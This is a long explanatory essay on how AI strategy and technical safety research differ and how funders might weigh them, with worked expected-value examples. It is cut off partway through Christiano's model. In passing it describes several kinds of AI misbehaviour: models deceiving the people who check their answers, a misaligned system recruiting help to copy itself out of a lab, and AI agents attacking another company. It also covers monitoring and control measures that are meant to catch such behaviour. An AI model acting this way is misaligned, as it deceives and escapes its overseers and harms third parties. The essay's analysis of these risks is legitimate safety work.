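# AI strategy and technical AI safety: how they differ and how to weigh one against the other

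## What are technical safety work and AI strategy?

Technical safety work and AI strategy both aim to reduce the risk from advanced artificial intelligence. Technical safety work is research and engineering that make AI systems behave as intended, or show whether they do. AI strategy concerns choices about which systems to build, how fast to build them, what rules to set, and which safety projects to support. Funders and researchers have to weigh one against the other because time spent developing an alignment technique can't also be spent working on a treaty. The comparison is difficult, partly because "strategy" has two meanings that are easily confused.

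### Advanced AI and the outcomes at stake

There is no agreed point at which AI becomes "advanced". Dewey (2017), the officer in charge of AI risk at the Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder, focused on effects. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, he used "transformative AI" for systems whose impact would match or exceed that of the Industrial or Agricultural Revolution. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from the company Google DeepMind, focuses on ability. It plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that equals or beats the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Under either definition, progress could continue past the human level.

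The worst outcome considered here is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Shah and colleagues plan against a wider class, "severe harm", and decline to say exactly where it begins. They say only that a self-driving car crash falls below it, since human drivers regularly cause fatal crashes, and that an existential catastrophe clearly falls within it. A safe outcome here means a future in which people have developed advanced AI without an existential catastrophe. Such a future could still include mass unemployment and a great deal of fraud.

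Misuse and misalignment are two frequently discussed routes to catastrophe. Misuse occurs when a user deliberately instructs a system to cause harm against the developer's intent, for instance by getting its help with a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Misalignment occurs when the system itself acts against the developer's intent. Shah and colleagues give the example of a system that produces confident answers that survive human checking, even though the system "knows" they are wrong. They use "know" loosely, to include a bias that training has left in the model. A system is aligned if it tries to do what its users or developers intend.

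The probability of a safe outcome has to be a degree of belief, meaning how confident a person should be, on the available evidence, that things will go well. It can't be calculated from past cases, as an insurer does with house fires, because nobody can count how many civilisations have built advanced AI and survived. The belief is *reasoned* if the person can give grounds for it, changes it when the evidence changes, and keeps it consistent with their other beliefs. For example, someone who gives a safe outcome a 90% chance cannot consistently give catastrophe a 20% chance.

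Dewey's talk gives an estimate of this kind for a different event. He put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at more than 10%, based on conversations with many AI researchers. He named a calendar year because his organisation had said "20 years" the year before, and he did not want the date to slide whenever someone repeated the estimate. No single event will prove a 10% estimate right or wrong, but with a fixed date, the outcome can at least count as evidence for or against it.

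When we say that a project raises the probability of a safe outcome, we are comparing how confident we would be in that outcome with the project and without it. If a well-informed person would be 80% confident without the project and 80.1% confident with it, the project raises the probability by a tenth of a percentage point. No experiment will measure that difference directly, so the argument has to explain what the project changes, who acts differently as a result, and what follows.

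### The division in 2017 and 2018

*Optimizing AI Safety Research*, a Future of Life Institute interview from about 2017 with Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, gives an early version of the division between technical and strategic safety research. Technical work keeps machines safe as they grow more capable by making them more predictable, more transparent and better aligned. The interview's examples are Stuart Russell's research on reinforcement learning (training a system by reward) and Dan Weld's on machine learning that people can explain. Strategic work examines how society can best prepare for powerful AI. Its examples are Allan Dafoe, who studied the international politics of AI and advised governments and laboratories, and Wendell Wallach, who studied forms of global governance.

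In the interview, strategy work also includes setting priorities among safety projects. Cotton-Barratt described this as "analyzing the safety landscape itself", which means asking what kinds of work the field will have plenty of and what kinds it will lack, and steering resources accordingly. This is very different from advising a government, and it can lead to more technical work, for example if an analyst concludes that the field needs more people on reinforcement learning.

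Dewey cut the subject along another line. He sorted risks, where Cotton-Barratt had sorted work. Misalignment risks arise if most human influence on the world comes to flow through AI systems and their operators cannot make the systems reliably pursue the intended objectives. His simplest illustration was a picture of a panda, altered so that an image-recognition system gets it wrong, and he warned that such fragility does not give a full picture of the problem. Strategic risks arise from the way powerful actors react to the prospect of transformative AI. A government might start a pre-emptive conflict, or companies might race each other. A winner might also use its advantage against the interests of most people, which Dewey called misuse. (His misuser is the government or company that controls the technology. In the DeepMind paper it is a user whom the developer is trying to stop.)

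Work on AI risk does not divide along the same lines as the risks themselves. Racing is a strategic risk on Dewey's list, yet one reason he gave for fearing it is that racing developers spend less on safety, which makes accidents more likely. A law that requires developers to test their systems is aimed at misalignment but is not engineering work. Dewey did find that the two areas drew on different people. Academic machine learning already had researchers with the right skills for alignment, but he could point to no natural academic home for strategy and admitted that his organisation was not really sure how to build the field.

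Agrawal (2018) put the distinction more bluntly in *AI risk strategy*, the abstract for a discussion session at Cambridge University's Engineering Department in March 2018. It states that AI risk "has two components, safety and strategy". The plan was to analyze strategy and then use it to evaluate the leading technical research agendas, along with any other projects that affect the chance of a safe world. The abstract therefore uses "strategy" both for one of the two components and for the standard by which to judge the other.

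### How Google DeepMind draws the line

Shah and colleagues name four areas of risk. Two are misuse and misalignment, described above. The third is mistakes, where a system causes harm without knowing that it will. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. The fourth is structural risks, which come from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment would not have prevented the harm.

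The paper covers technical approaches to misuse and misalignment. It sets aside mistakes, because ordinary safety engineering such as testing should keep them from causing severe harm, and structural risks, because they are too varied and often call for new norms or institutions, which a single developer cannot supply. In the paper, the four areas can overlap. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it copy itself out of the laboratory, which would be both misuse and misalignment.

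Shah and colleagues' programme gives a fair idea of what technical safety work involves. Against misuse, developers test whether a model has a dangerous capability. If it does, they train the model to refuse harmful requests, restrict who can use it, monitor what users do, and guard the model's files against theft. Then they try to break their own defences. Against misalignment, there are two lines of defence. The first is to train an aligned model, which requires a way to tell good outputs from bad when the model knows more than the people checking it. Among other methods, Shah and colleagues suggest having two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. The second is to assume that training has failed and treat the model as an untrusted insider, with limited access and constant monitoring, so that even a misaligned system can do little damage. Some of these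 measures carry a safety cost, meaning that a developer gives up performance, money or time by using the safer system.

The authors are frank about what this leaves out. Technical solutions are "only half of the picture", and governance is "equally if not more important". Their argument for that is a concrete one. Suppose one company installs good safeguards against misuse and its competitors do not. An attacker simply switches to a competitor's system. The safeguard works exactly as designed and the world is hardly safer. Even for the two areas they chose as suitable for technical work, then, the result depends on what other companies decide. (Dafoe, the strategist of the 2017 interview, is one of the paper's authors.)

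### Governance and policy

People often use "governance" as a synonym for strategy, so it needs a definition. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) defines AI governance as the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. This includes statutes, companies' internal review boards and industry norms, as well as the research behind them, whether in law and economics or in computer science. Companies sometimes use the word more narrowly. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its safety practices line up with legal requirements in California and the European Union.

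A policy is a particular rule or plan that a government, company or other body adopts. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares policies that AI companies have written for themselves. These include conditions for halting development or deployment if the company's safeguards cannot manage the risk. "Social measures" is a useful general term for laws, agreements, company policies and norms that change how people build and use AI.

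### Two meanings of "strategy"

In one sense, strategy is the high-level study of which actions best serve a high-level goal, in this case a safe outcome. *A summary of current work in AI governance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes strategy as the part of governance work that tries to understand the future impacts of AI and what they imply for priorities. Convergence Analysis, a research group, has divided such research further into levels. A good example is *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which compares several geopolitical futures, including a lightly regulated world much like today's and one in which countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage. It concludes that the risk of catastrophe is unacceptable in every future except the one in which states build the means to halt dangerous AI development and use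 them.

In the other sense, strategy means non-technical work, such as drafting laws, negotiating agreements and persuading companies. Combining this distinction between technical and non-technical work with the one between analysis and execution gives four categories: technical analysis, technical execution, non-technical analysis and non-technical execution.

| | Technical means | Social means |
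|---|---|---|
| **Analysis** (working out what to do) | Judging which technical research agendas are worth pursuing, as in Agrawal's session | Comparing geopolitical futures to see which one states should aim for, as in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* |
| **Execution** (doing it) | Training models to find flaws in each other's answers, as Shah and colleagues suggest | Adopting a company policy with conditions for halting development, of the kind METR compares |

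"Execution" includes research when the research is the chosen project. A scientist who spends a year developing a new oversight method is executing, even if the work involves a lot of thinking.

"Strategy against technical work" can therefore mean either of two comparisons. The one across the table is between technical and social means, or whether another team of engineers would improve safety more than another team working for a law. The one down the table is between analysis and execution, or whether more thought about what to do would help more than more people doing what already looks best. The answers are largely independent. Someone can believe that engineers achieve more than lobbyists but that both are choosing their projects badly, so the field should hire an analyst next. That person favours technical work in the first comparison and strategy in the second.

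The two comparisons also depend on different facts. Analysis makes AI safer only by redirecting other people's effort, so its value depends on how much effort there is to redirect, how badly people would otherwise have aimed it, and whether they listen. Whether a law would do more good than a monitoring system depends instead on whether legislators would pass the law, whether companies would obey it, and whether the monitoring works.

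Many writers use "AI strategy" to cover both strategic analysis and social measures, and "strategic work" is a convenient name for this broad sense. It covers three of the four cells, leaving one for technical safety work. This makes the two awkward to compare, because evidence about one kind of strategic work may not apply to the others. For example, evidence that lobbying tends to backfire would count against one of the three cells but have no bearing on whether analysts should keep ranking alignment agendas.

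### Cases on the border

Real projects often combine the cells, and it helps to see how.

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, developers write tasks that stand in for some harmful ability, such as carrying out a cyberattack, and decide in advance what score would indicate that the model could do real damage. Then they try to get the model to score as highly as it can. Shah and colleagues treat this as technical safety work. Reuel and colleagues list reliable evaluations among the problems of technical AI *governance*, which they distinguish from safety research because it does not aim to improve the safety of systems directly. Both classifications are defensible, because running the test is technical work but does not itself make the model less dangerous. The benefit comes when somebody acts on the result, for instance under one of the company policies that METR describes. If the company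 has promised nothing and no law applies, the evaluation may change very little. But a company that has promised to stop at some level of danger needs evaluations to know when it has reached that level.

Hardware that verifies compliance with a treaty is a purer case of engineering that serves a social measure. Reuel and colleagues list open problems such as verifying where AI chips are, checking what computations they are running, and building hardware that resists tampering. They say that many of the tools they discuss are hypothetical, and they warn that a mechanism for monitoring large AI projects could also be used to spy on ordinary users of the same hardware. This work counts as technical if projects are sorted by skill, because a chip engineer would have to do it, but it doesn't change how an AI system behaves. It lets one government check that another is complying with an agreement,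 and it loses most of its value if governments never sign one. By contrast, a developer can use an alignment technique with no treaty in force.

This suggests sorting projects by how they would change the outcome. Whatever degrees its staff hold, a project belongs with technical safety work if it would change the outcome through the behaviour of AI systems, and with social measures if it would do so through what people decide. Sorting by skill is still the right method for someone choosing a career or hiring a team, but it is a poor guide to what would have to go right for a project to matter.

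Safety cases are harder to classify because the same document involves both technical safety work and AI strategy. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it should require structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on its most advanced models. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", since the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult to reach with systems whose behaviour changes at each new level of capability.

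Such a document is largely technical. According to Shah and colleagues, the simplest argument is inability, meaning that tests show the model could not cause severe harm even if it tried. They warn that this argument may soon stop applying. A developer might then argue that its monitors would catch a harmful action in time to prevent the harm, and support this with trials in which a red team (people who play the attacker) makes the model attempt something harmful.

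The procedure around the safety case is organisational, and the journalist 卜 describes it in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI issues safety guidelines for AI training"). Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to answer it. Senior reviewers then read the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff do not acknowledge a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, as part of a tightening after its AI agents attacked another company in July. The reviewers need the technical tests to have something to judge, but a commercially eager company could file the argument and carry on if they had no veto. It may therefore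 be impossible to say whether the technical or the social part prevented an accident.

Choosing which alignment agenda to fund is strategic analysis, as Cotton-Barratt's account implies, even though all the options are technical. For example, Dewey's programme favoured research on how systems can learn human goals and on how they can stay reliable in unfamiliar situations, and it considered whether each proposal would be useful if AGI arrived within about 20 years. Nobody can answer that from the proposal alone. The DeepMind paper also relies on strategic analysis. It treats powerful AI by 2030 as plausible, so it concentrates on methods that developers could apply to present systems at short notice, and gives less attention to more theoretical research that might offer stronger guarantees but arrive too late. Nearly every technical research agenda includes some strategic analysis, whether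 or not anybody has written it down and checked it.

A proposal from late 2026 combines social and technical measures even more closely. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki asked rival laboratories to agree on limits for their most powerful models. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Developers would promise not to exceed them until they understood their models' behaviour better and had better tools for monitoring it. The promise is a social measure, but it relies on a technical measurement, and only technical safety work can meet the conditions for lifting it. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be, and deciding that is the hardest part of the analysis.

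A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they reasoned that people might struggle to control a system far beyond their understanding, even if its developers had built it to do what humans intend. OpenAI has a commercial interest in rules that bind its rivals as well as itself, and said openly that its own pause in September had put it at a competitive disadvantage, but the argument does not depend on its motive. If the argument is right, developers could succeed at alignment as they ordinarily understand it and still have to decide how capable to make AI, a question that alignment techniques would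 not settle.

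## What can strategic analysis tell us that technical research cannot?

Engineers can find out how to build a more capable AI system, or a better-monitored one, but somebody also has to judge whether more of either would make the world safer or less safe. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people planning for advanced AI often can't make this judgment: "For many key parameters, we are radically uncertain even about their sign." A parameter here is any quantity people might try to raise or lower, such as the speed of computer chips or one AI developer's lead over the next. Its sign is positive if raising it makes a safe outcome more likely, and negative if raising it makes one less likely. Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson quoted this passage at the start of their case for strategic research, written for Convergence Analysis in 2019.

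Making a project more effective is only an improvement if the project does good, and we may not know whether it does. A programme made 25% more powerful is also 25% more harmful if it was already doing harm. According to *Superintelligence 29*, a reading group's summary of the book's last chapter, Bostrom therefore looked for work that would be good in many scenarios and on many moral views, and that would achieve a lot for the effort. He chose strategic analysis and building a base of capable people who could respond to new information. The summary lists technical safety work further down, among other things that might be cost-effective.

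One reader in the group asked why anyone should prefer work that is good under many assumptions to work that is better on average. The reader answered that this preference makes sense if people tend to overrate the benefits of their projects and underrate the harms. That seems plausible, but it is an extra premise, and the reader pointed out that Bostrom had not argued for it.

### Crucial considerations

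Much of strategic analysis, as Bostrom understands it, is a search for crucial considerations. A crucial consideration is a fact or argument that, once noticed, radically changes the estimated value of a course of action, or reverses its sign. In his talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) compared finding one to discovering on a hike that your compass is broken. The hiker has been fine-tuning the route and working out how much water to pour away to save weight, but that work is worthless because the compass needle has come loose.

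In his talk, Bostrom's best guess was that slower progress in computer hardware would be better, though most people would say that faster progress is good. Faster computers would probably bring advanced AI sooner, leaving less time to prepare. They might also let people build it by brute force, with little understanding of what they were doing, whereas developers with less computing power would need more insight. He did not think this settled the matter, because someone who expected another technology to wipe out humanity very soon might want to gamble on getting AI first.

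Measuring chips could not have produced that conclusion, because it depends on what people would do with the extra time and who could build AI at each price of computing, which chip designers don't study. The same reasoning applies far beyond chip design. Bostrom imagined a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list to help everyone work a little more efficiently. If the main effect is to speed up AI slightly, the secretary may have made the world worse.

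It's hard to know whether to take the mailing list as an insight or as a warning about this style of argument, and Bostrom supplied some grounds for the warning himself. He described what he called a deliberation ladder, a series of crucial considerations that point in alternating directions. His example was whether to fund nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules:

- Yes, because it could bring better medicine and clean energy.
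- No, because it could also bring new weapons of mass destruction.
- Yes, because someone will develop it anyway, and it had better be someone responsible.
- No, because the responsible people are already ahead, so more money would only bring the dangers sooner.
- Yes, because nobody will prepare seriously until a big project is under way, and a project that starts earlier will take longer to finish, which leaves more time to prepare.
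- No, because superintelligence could remove the risks of nanotechnology if it came first, and nanotechnology could not do the same for the risks of superintelligence.

He then added that people who openly opposed the funding would lose the goodwill of scientists, so they should probably not oppose it either. He saw no reason to think the series of considerations ended there.

Someone partway through such a series of arguments has equally good reasons to keep thinking and to distrust the current answer. Bostrom advised avoiding hasty steps that can't be undone, investing in more analysis, and revising one's estimates by less than each new argument seems to justify, since another may follow.

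### The Convergence scheme

Rozendal and colleagues call this kind of thinking strategy research and place it between values research and tactics research. In values research, people work out what matters and so arrive at a goal, such as minimising existential risk. In strategy research, they work out how to reach that goal, for instance how to divide money among several risks according to how large and how near each one is. In tactics research, they take one part of the resulting plan, such as reducing the competition to build human-level AI, and study a narrower question, such as how to foster trust between the American and Chinese governments. The last step is to carry out the plan.

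Two further kinds of research support all three levels of the scheme. Informing research establishes what the world is like, including when advanced AI might arrive. Improvement research makes other research better, for example by borrowing a useful model from economics. Facts alone don't tell people what to do. Rozendal and colleagues give the example of someone who hears about an improved method of writing genes but, without a strategy, has no idea what to do differently.

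Technical safety work can appear at several points in this scheme. Designing an oversight method for a chosen alignment agenda is close to tactics research, and an alignment experiment can be informing research if its result shows how hard the whole problem is likely to be. Technical research therefore helps to answer strategic questions, but deciding how to act on a result also requires judgements about governments, companies and time.

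According to Rozendal and colleagues, people who skip strategy research still have a strategy, but they haven't examined it. They may assume, for example, that if something seems important, they should try to persuade influential people of it. In a young field, such assumptions are often wrong, because nobody has thought about them for long or tested them against experience.

To decide how much of each kind of research to do, the Convergence group proposes that the total value produced at each level follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Strategy research starts slowly because people who are unsure of their values often work on questions that turn out not to matter to them. The questions are also tangled, so researchers must separate them and define terms before they can answer anything. Progress speeds up once the goals are clearer, because researchers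 can discard irrelevant questions in advance, and each good piece of work gives them ideas for several more. It slows again when researchers have answered the big questions or found them intractable. The remaining questions are conceptually hard, need information that nobody has yet, or belong to a lower level. By then an extra researcher would do more good on tactics.

The practical rule is to "do research at the highest level that is most sensitive to new information". Someone should move from values to strategy once more moral philosophy is unlikely to change the goal much, and from strategy to tactics once more strategy research is unlikely to change the plan much. The rule is about where to add the next researcher or dollar, so good moral philosophers can stay where they are. Some tactics research is also worth doing early, because it may clear up a strategic question or be useful under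 many plans.

In 2019 Rozendal and colleagues judged that work on existential risk should focus on strategy. They pointed to basic disagreements about how the total risk divides among its causes, when AI might improve very rapidly, and whether civilisation could recover from a collapse. They also cited past discoveries that had changed priorities, such as the realisation that AI and synthetic biology might be existential risks. These are good examples, but the curve itself is a proposal without data behind it, and the post that introduced it also explained why Convergence should exist.

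### What it is worth to know the sign

A small calculation with invented numbers shows when analysis pays. Suppose a funder is considering a large programme. The funder thinks there is a 60% chance that the programme would cut the risk of existential catastrophe by 2 percentage points, and a 40% chance that it would raise the risk by 2 points. If the funder goes ahead without further research, the expected cut in risk is

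0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4 points.

That beats doing nothing, so the funder should go ahead. But suppose an analyst could first find out the sign for certain. The funder would then run the programme only if it was beneficial, and would do nothing otherwise:

0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2 points.

Knowing the sign adds 0.8 points, which is twice what the programme is worth without that knowledge.

Real analysts make mistakes. Suppose they reach the right verdict 75% of the time, whether the programme is good or bad. There is a 45% chance (0.6 × 0.75) that the programme is good and they approve it, and a 10% chance (0.4 × 0.25) that it is bad and they approve it. A funder who follows their advice can expect (0.45 − 0.10) × 2 = 0.7 points, so the study adds 0.3 points.

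If the analysts are right only 60% of the time, the same sum gives (0.36 − 0.16) × 2 = 0.4 points, exactly what the funder would have got without them. This is because the funder starts out 60% confident that the programme is good, and a rejection from analysts who are right 60% of the time lowers that confidence only to 50%, which is no reason to change course.

| How often the analysts are right | Expected cut in risk | Gain from the study |
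|---|---|---|
| No study | 0.4 points | – |
| 60% | 0.4 points | 0 |
| 75% | 0.7 points | 0.3 points |
| 100% | 1.2 points | 0.8 points |

When the possible benefit and the possible harm are the same size, a study adds nothing unless the analysts' chance of being right exceeds the funder's initial confidence. A funder who starts at 50–50 gains 0.2 points even from analysts who are right 60% of the time, while one who starts 90% confident gains nothing from analysts who are right 75% of the time. So Bostrom's case for analysis is strongest where people know least about whether the effect is good or bad. Unfortunately, those are probably also the questions on which it is hardest to be right 75% of the time.

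We can use the same numbers to roughly compare the better study with technical work. If a technical team made the programme 25% more powerful, so that it raised or lowered the risk by 2.5 points, the expected cut would rise from 0.4 to 0.5 points. That gain is a third of what the better study offers. If the team doubled the programme's power, the gain would be 0.4 points, more than the study offers. Whether analysis or technical work is more useful depends on how uncertain we are about whether the programme raises or lowers the risk, how reliable the analysts are, and how much the engineers can improve the programme.

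### Can analysts find the answers?

The main dispute is about reliability. In a comment on the Convergence post, the researcher Max Daniel argued that this kind of research had found almost all the crucial considerations it reliably could. He thought many more existed, but doubted that anyone would find them by sitting at a desk and asking, for example, how to divide resources among existential risks. The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford had put a lot of effort into such questions. If more effort were still very valuable, he said, he would expect to be able to name more specific results from the previous five years.

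Daniel credited earlier work with some real insights, such as the finding that humanity faces far more existential risk from its own activities than from nature. The remaining questions seemed to him either intractable or impossible to answer without close knowledge of a particular setting, such as a government or a funder. He preferred easier projects, such as interviewing American officials about how they understand AI, or listing capability milestones for forecasters. These count as "informing research" in the Convergence scheme. He described his overall view as weakly held.

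Kristoffersson replied that he was more optimistic. He agreed that strategy research without any data or tactical knowledge would be useless, but thought a modest amount of both could support valuable work. Daniel said their predictions differed and that Convergence could prove him wrong by producing valuable results within a few years, and Kristoffersson accepted this test.

It's a fair test, but slow progress would not settle it, because an S-curve is flat at both ends. If strategy researchers produce little for five years, they may have run out of questions they can answer, as Daniel thought, or they may still be sorting out their concepts, as Rozendal and colleagues thought. Someone inside the field would see much the same thing in either case. Only a run of clear successes would distinguish between the two explanations, and it would support Convergence's view.

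Rozendal and colleagues had argued that analysis is safer than action when people don't know what works. Approaching the wrong policymakers, or approaching them badly, could make governments take existential risk less seriously, whereas a general recommendation leaves more time to catch a mistake before anyone acts on it. Strategic research can do harm too, for instance by spreading dangerous knowledge. Daniel answered that some contact with the world is both safe and informative, such as working in government without pushing for anything. Rozendal conceded this smaller point, agreeing that the post should have warned against trying to change things, not against interacting with them. This matters for the comparison with technical work because a would-be strategist can learn a lot by taking an ordinary job.

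Other critics doubt that anyone can make the forecasts that strategy needs. When Convergence posted the same argument on LessWrong, one commenter asked how strategy research could be valuable when people are so poor at predicting events in the areas that matter. Convergence replied that strategy research is how people would get better at predicting. That reply is weak because it assumes that the research works.

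A better reply is that strategists often need less than a forecast. Bostrom could favour slower hardware progress without saying when advanced AI would arrive, as long as he thought later was better than sooner. He recommended looking for "signposts", quantities concrete enough that people can tell whether an action increases them, and simple enough that people can be fairly sure whether an increase is good or bad. He thought international peace and cooperation looked like a good signpost, but not economic growth, because he found it very difficult to judge whether more growth would be good or bad. Still, an analyst who thinks the next consideration is as likely as not to reverse the conclusion is no more reliable than a coin toss, which has no value in the calculation above.

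Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu's research arm, took the doubt further. In an interview reproduced in *Superintelligence 29*, he compared preventing AI from turning evil to fighting overpopulation on Mars: it might matter in hundreds of years, but he didn't know how to work on it productively. His objection applied to technical safety work as much as to strategy. It also relied partly on the state of the technology at the time, when machine translators were far worse than human ones, and that part is now outdated. A participant in the reading group made a point that still holds. Overpopulation on Mars would be easy to see coming, but the moment when useful work on AI becomes possible might pass unnoticed, or come too late.

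I think weak feedback is a more serious problem than the difficulty of forecasting. A red team that attacks a monitoring system learns within days whether the attack got through, and a company learns from its profits whether its strategy was any good. Rozendal admitted in the discussion that organisations working on existential risk have nothing comparable, and Rozendal and colleagues concede in the post that it is hard to judge what a strategy project was worth even after it has finished. The calculation above assumed that the funder knew how reliable the analysts were. In practice nobody tracks how often analysts are right, so a funder can't easily tell those who are right 75% of the time from those who are right 60% of the time, though only the first group is worth hiring. Rozendal and colleagues say that strategy research is self-correcting because its practitioners can ask whether to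 continue with it, but the practitioners would be using the same untested judgement to answer.

### Findings nobody acts on, and Dafoe's answer

A correct finding is useless if nobody acts on it. In the invented example, if there is only a one-in-three chance that the funder will listen to the 75% analysts, the value of their study falls from 0.3 points to 0.1. Rozendal and colleagues acknowledge that the field may already have enough good strategic advice and too few people willing and able to follow it. They found it hard to say how likely this is, but if it is true, money would do more good spent on lobbying or building coalitions. They also note that research takes time to have an effect, so the case for it is weaker if advanced AI is close.

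Allan Dafoe, who directed the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that strategic research can be useful even if nobody follows a particular report. At some point executives, generals, diplomats or heads of state will make important choices about AI, and research is useful if it helps them choose well. It can do this by answering a specific question in writing, but also by producing advisers who understand the subject, giving them the standing to be heard, and building a shared sense of the dangers. Dafoe uses the term "product model" for the view that only the written answers count. That model suits vaccine research, where everyone knows in advance what success would look like. He prefers a "field-building model", in which most of the benefit comes from the people whom the research trains, tests and makes credible.

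Dafoe illustrates this with the control of nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and his account helped the physicist Leo Szilard see early on that the world would need some form of global control. But when governments tried to agree on it in 1945 and 1946, the result depended on details that nobody could have foreseen, including quarrels over Eastern Europe and the personalities of a few officials. A plan from 1913 would have been useless by then, but people with the right knowledge and the trust of those in power were useful. Dafoe likewise thinks that any detailed plan for international control of AI written many years ahead is almost sure to fail, but that the people who try to write one will be better prepared when the time comes.

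His advice therefore differs from the Convergence rule. He suggests that researchers get a feel for the whole landscape rather than hunt for the single most valuable problem, because nobody knows enough to identify it. He also thinks most of them should still concentrate on producing good research, much as governments award grants on scientific merit even when their goal is a supply of experts.

Dafoe estimates that about 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from something other than its findings, which would make a typical governance study worth five times as much as its findings alone. For technical safety research, he thinks the findings count for more, though still for less than half. If he is right, people who compare the two fields by their published results undervalue both, and governance research more. But he doesn't explain how he arrived at 80%, and as the head of a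 governance research centre he had an interest in a high figure. His argument also makes failure harder to detect, because supporters can always say that a report nobody used was good training for the people who wrote it. To check the claim, one would have to follow the researchers for some years and see whether they reached positions of influence and gave good advice there.

### The record since 2019

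Kristoffersson and Daniel agreed on a test, and enough time has passed to apply it, though the results are limited. Convergence Analysis continued its work, and one follow-up, *Four components of strategy research*, divides the subject into parts, beginning with mapping the space of possibilities. It covers how to do strategy research, which isn't the kind of discovery that would have proved Daniel wrong.

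*Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (MichaelA and MaxRa, 2023) gives some idea of how the field saw itself three years after the exchange. In late 2022, MichaelA and MaxRa wrote to 229 people they considered knowledgeable about AI governance and its long-term effects, and 107 replied. They asked how humanity might get through the arrival of transformative AI, and how respondents would feel about funding each of 53 intermediate goals. They ran the survey because limited strategic clarity still seemed to be a key bottleneck. They cited Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who had spent hundreds of hours discussing such goals with experienced people in the field and had found very little agreement on which goals were even beneficial on balance, or on whether faster or slower AI progress would lower the risk. Bostrom had offered a guess about the effect of faster or slower progress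 in 2014.

Both sides can cite this disagreement as support. If people still dispute whether AI progress is good or bad on balance, then finding out would be very valuable, as Rozendal and colleagues said. But years of work had not settled the question, which is what Daniel would have expected. The disagreement also doesn't prove that nobody has found the answer, since somebody may have done so without convincing the others.

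More recent events slightly strengthen the case for strategic analysis. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2025 comparison of geopolitical futures reaches a definite ranking, the sort of result Convergence hoped for, although nobody can yet check whether it is right. In late 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist asked rival laboratories to accept limits on their most powerful models, which fits Bostrom's guess that AI should arrive somewhat more slowly than it otherwise would. However, OpenAI's own agents had attacked another company a few months earlier, and that incident could have prompted the request without any influence from strategic analysis.

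Dafoe's own career gives his account some support. He went from academic research on the politics of AI to co-writing Google DeepMind's 2025 plan for technical safety, so someone trained in governance research was present when a leading developer decided what its engineers should work on. But one successful career isn't enough evidence for an estimate of 80%, and he might have reached the same position by another route.

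For a funder choosing today, the safest strategic analysis to pay for is work that informs a decision somebody is about to make. Daniel, despite his doubts, was enthusiastic about work that would immediately help a large funder divide its money. DeepMind's choice of methods it could apply at short notice was such a decision, because it depended on whether powerful AI by 2030 was plausible. Analysts working on such a question have someone waiting for the answer, and they will find out within a few years whether they were right.

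## How do technical and social measures combine?

A funder choosing between technical and social work on AI safety needs to know how the two combine. If a good treaty can make up for poor alignment techniques, the funder can back whichever is cheaper. If each is useless without the other, the funder should back whichever is lagging behind. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano writes in *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, an essay on the website Arbital, that any solution needs progress on both sides, but that strength on one can compensate for weakness on the other.

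### Christiano's model

Christiano calls an AI system *efficient* if it does its tasks as cheaply and as well as any other system people could build with the available technology. He calls it *safe* if it applies its efforts as its users would want, so that they keep effective control of most of the money or influence it acquires.

He puts rough numbers on both. Efficiency is the cost of the cheapest system that can do the task divided by the cost of the system being measured, so a system that costs ten times as much is 10% efficient. Safety is the share of the system's output that the user can expect to capture. The rest goes to ends the user didn't choose.

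In the simplest version of the model, a system's output is proportional to its efficiency. As an invented example, suppose the cheapest system is unsafe and produces 100 units on a given budget, of which its user captures 95. A perfectly safe system that is 90% as efficient produces 90 units on the same budget, and its user captures all of them. Someone who cares only about the return will pick the unsafe system. Christiano adds that some users may prefer an unsafe system because they share its values, or because someone who does is paying them to use it.

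A loss of five units in a hundred can grow because people reinvest what they earn. If unsafe systems are much more productive, the resources invested in them grow faster than everything else, and people's share of influence shrinks. Christiano estimates that a tenfold productivity advantage would multiply the relative influence of the unsafe resources by 30 to 1,000 in a decade.

He doesn't show the sum, but ordinary compound growth roughly reproduces it. If most resources grow at a continuous rate *g* per year, and the unsafe ones grow *k* times as fast, then after *t* years the unsafe resources have gained on the rest by a factor of

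e^((*k* − 1)*gt*).

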